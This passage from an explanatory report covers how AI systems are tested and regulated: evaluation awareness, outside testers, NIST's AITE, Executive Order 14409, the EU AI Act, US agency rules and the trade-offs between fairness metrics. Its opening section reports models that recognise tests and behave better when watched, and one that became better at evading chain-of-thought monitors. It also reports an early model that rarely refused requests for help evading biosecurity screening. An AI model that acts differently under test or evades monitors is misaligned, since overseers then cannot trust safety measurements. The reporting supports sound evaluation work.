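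Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests as tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a failure rate of 0.1%. If the next version recognises 99% of tests, the measured rate falls to 0.01%, and the model looks ten times safer even though it still misbehaves in 1% of real tasks.

Real models may not change their behaviour that much, but this is hard to check. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, Anthropic found fewer explicit remarks about being tested than for the previous version. Other analysis suggested that the model could often distinguish tests from real use even when its output did not mention testing, according to a passage quoted by Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much. Apollo Research, an outside group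 that tests models for deception, was more cautious. According to a passage quoted by Ivanov, it found no extreme misbehaviour in early versions, but it did not consider its results strong evidence because there were so many remarks about testing.

The trend has continued in OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), summarised in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task before answering. The two models scored similarly on most alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mowshowitz argues that equal scores are a bad sign if the tests have become easier to recognise. OpenAI had already added a warning to its *GPT-6 Astra System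 Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures does not establish reliability.

METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reached a similar view after testing GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could become more worried if future models showed far less bad behaviour, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. It does not think traditional pre-release testing can settle whether they have, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems. METR valued that OpenAI monitored its own internal use of the model and was willing to share the incidents it found. Developers can also make tests harder for models to recognise. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI drew some of its difficult test requests from real use.

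### Outside testers

OpenAI both built the April 2025 update and decided whether it had passed. It now also gives outsiders early access to its largest releases. The GPT-6 Astra card includes evaluations by Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute tested the model's alignment and how well monitors could detect misbehaviour from its reasoning and actions. The institute also tested GPT-6.2 and, according to Mowshowitz's review, found misaligned behaviour.

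*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, shows that such a test can lead a developer to correct a model before release. SecureBio got access on 26 October and sent its first findings four days later. With OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, an early version of the model rarely refused requests for help in evading the screening of dangerous biological material. OpenAI supplied a corrected version, which refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

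Versions with all the filters in place had refused throughout, so ordinary users could not have exploited the gap. But a second layer of protection is useful only if it works when the first fails, and a test of the complete product would have missed this fault. The exercise took less than three weeks and covered one type of risk, which SecureBio knew to look for.

To deal with contamination, NIST started a programme in July 2026, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, that tests models on data their developers never see. Participation is voluntary. Outside researchers can supply data and tasks, and NIST scores every model on the same data with the same metrics. In the first three tasks, models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to add language tasks later, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

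Keeping the test data secret stops developers from training on it, but outsiders then cannot check whether the questions are good. Construct validity therefore depends on how carefully NIST and its contributors choose the tasks.

### Executive Order 14409

The US government also tests the most powerful models for security risks. Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier agreed to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that the agreements did not make the testing public or cover every leading company.

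On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, agencies must develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. These provisions cannot be used to create a compulsory licence or permit.

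CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it. It was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Conner's title calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, although the order says otherwise.

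Some secrecy is hard to avoid, because a published test of hacking ability could help attackers and could end up in training data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects instead that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. An error in the tests could then go unnoticed. The paper proposes having federally funded research centres assess the tests independently. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money.

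The order's tests measure only what a model could do in a cyberattack. They do not cover bias, everyday reliability or sycophancy, so the government could test a model with the April 2025 fault for a month without checking for that fault.

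## Testing duties in law: the EU AI Act and US federal agencies

Legislators, like testers, can't write down the right output for every loan application or CV, so they can't order a developer to produce it. The European Union's AI Act and the US government's rule for its own agencies regulate the testing instead. Both require somebody to test a system before use, keep a record and accept responsibility for the remaining risk, but neither sets a maximum error rate.

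### What the EU requires of high-risk systems

The AI Act became law in 2024. Its testing duties apply to "high-risk" systems, a category based mainly on how a system is used. Annex III lists uses such as hiring, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Annex I adds AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. In the EU, the bank's loan model, a CV screener and a police face search would all count as high-risk.

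The main testing duty is in Article 9, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. Before putting a system on the market, the provider, usually the company that developed it, must test it "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose. A metric might be the false positive rate, and its threshold 5%. The provider must choose both in advance, so it can't look at the results and then pick the measure on which the system did best.

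The Act does not define what makes a threshold "probabilistic". A sensible reading is that a test gives only an estimate, so the provider must also decide how sure it needs to be. Suppose the threshold is 5% and a test of 500 cases finds 20 false positives, a rate of 4%. By the standard error formula, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2.2% to 5.8%, so the estimate is below the threshold but the top of the range is above it. With 2,000 cases and the same 4% rate, the top of the range falls to 4.9%, which is also below the threshold. Article 9 leaves the provider to decide whether the estimate or the top of the range must meet the threshold.

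Article 10 covers the data for training, tuning and testing. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system, which addresses the kind of trouble hospitals had with a sepsis model developed elsewhere. Providers must look for, and take steps to correct, biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also state their assumptions about what the data measure. If the makers of the hospital cost score had stated their assumption that cost measures need for care, a reviewer could have disputed it.

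To calculate error rates by ethnicity, a developer needs data on people's ethnicity, which EU data protection law treats as especially sensitive. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards. Amendments passed in 2026 extend the legal basis for this, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Under Article 15, a high-risk system must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and its instructions for use must include its level of accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Robustness here means coping with errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. If a system keeps learning after deployment, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs become its future training data.

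Customers can check a declared figure, but it can mislead them if they don't know how the provider defined a correct answer, as with Epic's figures for its sepsis model.

### Who checks, and from when

For most uses in Annex III, the provider checks its own compliance, signs a declaration and puts a CE mark on the system. Biometric systems, including face recognition, need an outside assessment unless the provider has fully applied official standards. AI in medical devices goes through the existing device approval process, which often involves an outside body. National authorities can later inspect any high-risk system and demand its documentation. They can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

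None of these duties is in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it postponed the Annex III duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*.

The delay is largely due to missing harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the EU officially lists such a standard, the law presumes that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers. In 2023 the Commission asked two bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on accuracy, robustness, data quality and other parts of the Act. They missed the original deadline of April 2025, and no standard was ready when the Commission proposed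 the delay in November 2025.

Even finished standards are unlikely to set thresholds, because a standard that covers loans, exams and border control can hardly give one acceptable error rate for all three. It can, however, specify how providers should calculate an error rate and report its uncertainty.

### The rule for US agencies

The US rule is *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, numbered M-25-21, that replaced a similar one from the Biden administration. It covers only the federal government's own use of AI, excludes national security systems, and exempts intelligence agencies from the testing duties.

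AI is "high-impact" under the memorandum if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions with a legal or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, jobs, health or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects "expected real-world outcomes". Agencies often buy AI without getting the code, model or data. They can still test it by sending it inputs and observing the outputs, or by giving the vendor test data and receiving the results. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, the quality of its data and its possible effects on rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

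The memorandum does not specify which error rates to measure, for which groups, or how low they should be. It also leaves out programs that follow only human-written rules, so it could exclude one like the St George's admissions program, whose author set its weights by hand to match past decisions.

Each agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days and review it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Pilot programs are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the officer certifies them, although agencies should still apply the safeguards where practicable.

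### What agencies have reported

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the requirements or stop using the system. Their combined list for 2025 contains 3,611 uses of AI, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). About 12% are high-impact. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an unofficial tally of the government's data file, shows what agencies had entered about testing for those 445 uses:

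| Pre-deployment testing | High-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Established | 45 |
| In progress | 82 |
| Nothing stated | 318 |

The table probably makes agencies look worse than they were. An empty field doesn't prove that nobody tested the system, and many of the uses were not yet in operation. The file may also lack later updates. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs, which has nearly half of all high-impact uses, completed the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed ones around the deadline.

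Other agencies avoided the requirements by reclassifying deployed uses as not high-impact. The Department of Energy did this for two uses and the Environmental Protection Agency for one. Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one in use at the Department of Energy, for a document-search tool, even though the department did not class the tool as high-impact.

The Department of Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, three months late. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026), Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group, objected most strongly to an entry from Customs and Border Protection. The agency had removed the high-impact label from a traveller identity tool without giving a reason and deleted its description of safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate tool back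 to the pilot stage, where the exemption can apply, although the department said the tool had been operational since September 2025. FedScoop reported that in January the department was already using Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app for law enforcement, while several of its required safeguards were incomplete.

Agencies can also avoid the testing duties by deciding that an AI system's output is not the "principal basis" for a decision. They decided that 110 of their listed uses were not high-impact, although the memorandum presumes that they are, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many argued that the AI only informed a human decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policy, told FedScoop that it would be much easier to determine whether AI was part of the decision at all than whether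 it was the principal basis.

In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management applied the "principal basis" test to hiring. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) advises agencies that software for screening or ranking applicants is typically not high-impact if an official independently reviews the whole application and bases the decision on it. If officials merely approve the software's output, the use is high-impact and the testing duties apply.

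That distinction is reasonable in principle but hard to check. An official who reads every application in full saves little time by using the software, so officials are constantly tempted to rely on the summary. Human reviewers also did little to correct the hospital cost score, although doctors could see the patients' records. An agency that skips the testing because an official reviews each case therefore needs evidence that the review changes decisions when the software is wrong.

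### Two fair scores that can't coexist

An agency or company that tests for fairness has to choose what to measure, and some reasonable measures conflict with each other. The best-known dispute concerned COMPAS, a score that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would commit another crime. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS had rated 45% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as higher-risk, compared with 23% of the white defendants who did not. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, which can be true even when the error rates differ as ProPublica found.

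Suppose the bank's loan model scores each applicant as having either a 60% or a 10% chance of default. To test the model, the bank lends to everyone in two groups of 1,000. In group A, 200 people default, and in group B, 400 do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants with a score of 60% | 200, of whom 120 default | 600, of whom 360 default |
| Applicants with a score of 10% | 800, of whom 80 default | 400, of whom 40 default |
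| False positive rate (repayers with a score of 60%) | 80/800 = 10% | 240/600 = 40% |
| False negative rate (defaulters with a score of 10%) | 80/200 = 40% | 40/400 = 10% |

The score is perfectly calibrated because, in both groups, exactly 60% of people with the high score and 10% of people with the low score default. But people who would repay are four times as likely to get the high score in group B as in group A.

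The bank could try to give group B the same error rates as group A. The model would then give the high score to 240 of the 400 defaulters in group B and to 60 of the 600 repayers. Of those 300 people, 80% would default, so a score of 60% would no longer match the actual default rate.

No cleverer model can avoid this. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved it in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). Let p be the share of a group that defaults, x the average score of its repayers and y the average score of its defaulters. If the score is calibrated, all the scores in the group add up to the number of defaulters. Dividing by the size of the group gives

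(1 − p)x + py = p.

Unless y = 1, this can be rearranged as

x/(1 − y) = p/(1 − p).

If both groups have the same x and y, the left side is the same for both. If their default rates differ, the right side differs, so the equation can't hold for both groups. The only exception is y = 1, which makes x = 0. Every defaulter then has a score of 100% and every repayer a score of 0%, which is perfect prediction. In the bank's two-score model, equal error rates would make x and y equal across the groups, so the proof also rules out equal error rates.

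Alexandra Chouldechova reached a similar result in 2017 for yes-or-no decisions. If v is the share of flagged people who default, then

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − false negative rate).

For group A this is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.6, or 10%, and for group B it is 0.667 × 0.667 × 0.9, or 40%. A score with many possible values can be calibrated and still have equal error rates at one cut-off. But by the formula, when the error rates are equal and any repayers are flagged, flagged people in the two groups must default at different rates.

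The conflict grows as the groups' default rates move further apart. If 22% of group B defaulted, with the same v and the same false negative rate as group A, its false positive rate would be 11.3% instead of 10%, a gap that few regulators would worry about.

### Naming a metric in advance

If a regulator required calibration and equal false positive and false negative rates across groups, no imperfect model could pass when the groups' underlying rates differ. Someone therefore has to decide which error matters most and who will suffer from it.

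For the bank's applicants, the main harm is being refused a loan they would have repaid, which is a reason to limit the gap in false positive rates between the two groups. But closing that gap might require a different cut-off for each group, which discrimination law may forbid. Calibration matters more where staff read the score as a probability, as a nurse might with a sepsis score. If a score of 60% meant an actual risk of 80% for some patients, staff would underestimate the danger to them.

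New York's audit law uses another measure, selection rates. If the bank lends only to people with the low score, it accepts 80% of group A and 40% of group B. The impact ratio is 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold, although the score is perfectly calibrated.

This conflict does not arise in police face searches, because their similarity scores do not need to be probabilities. A regulator can therefore ask for both the false-match rate and the missed-match rate to be equal across groups. It would still have to specify the groups, the largest acceptable gap between them and the number of people in the test.

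None of these measures protects against label bias. A score trained on arrests can be perfectly calibrated and still overstate the risk for a group that police arrest more often for the same behaviour. Developers therefore have to choose the label before they choose a fairness measure.

### Binding thresholds and outside testers

Supporters of stricter rules argue that a provider or agency that sets its own threshold can set an easy one. The Federation of American Scientists argues that the US memorandum makes consistent implementation harder by leaving so much to each agency. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology says that software can strongly influence a hiring decision and still fall outside the safeguards. The reclassifications in the agency lists support the case for an outside check, because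 the officials who removed the labels worked for the agencies that benefited.

Opponents of testing duties worry about delay. Adam Starr, the personnel office's chief information officer, wrote that "overly cautious" agencies had wrongly assumed that any use of AI in hiring was high-impact. In Europe, the 2026 amendments also simplified documentation requirements for small and medium-sized firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

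They also argue that developers will aim for a fixed metric at the expense of what it is supposed to measure. An employer can satisfy the four-fifths rule by accepting unqualified people, as in the earlier hiring example. A developer can also keep retraining and retesting a system until a version passes. If the limit is a 5% error rate on 500 test cases, a system with a true error rate of 6% has about a 20% chance of passing. If the developer retrains the model five times without improving it and tests each version on new cases, the chance that at least one version passes is about 67%.

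A stricter rule would require the top of the 95% range to be below 5%. The bad system would then pass less than 1% of the time, and would rarely pass even with five attempts. But a good system with a true rate of 4% would also fail about four times in five. To have an 80% chance of passing, its developer would need more than 3,000 test cases. That may be a minor expense for a large company, but a small firm that has to pay doctors to label each case might give up. With a single threshold and a small test, regulators can't make cheating harder and testing cheaper at the same time.

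Independent testers could keep their test cases secret and count every attempt, which would prevent much of the gaming of tests. They could also spread the cost, as when one laboratory tested the face search system that UK police forces share. Central testing works less well when a system's performance varies between customers. A central laboratory could have approved Epic's revised sepsis model, but each health system would still have had to test its own version.
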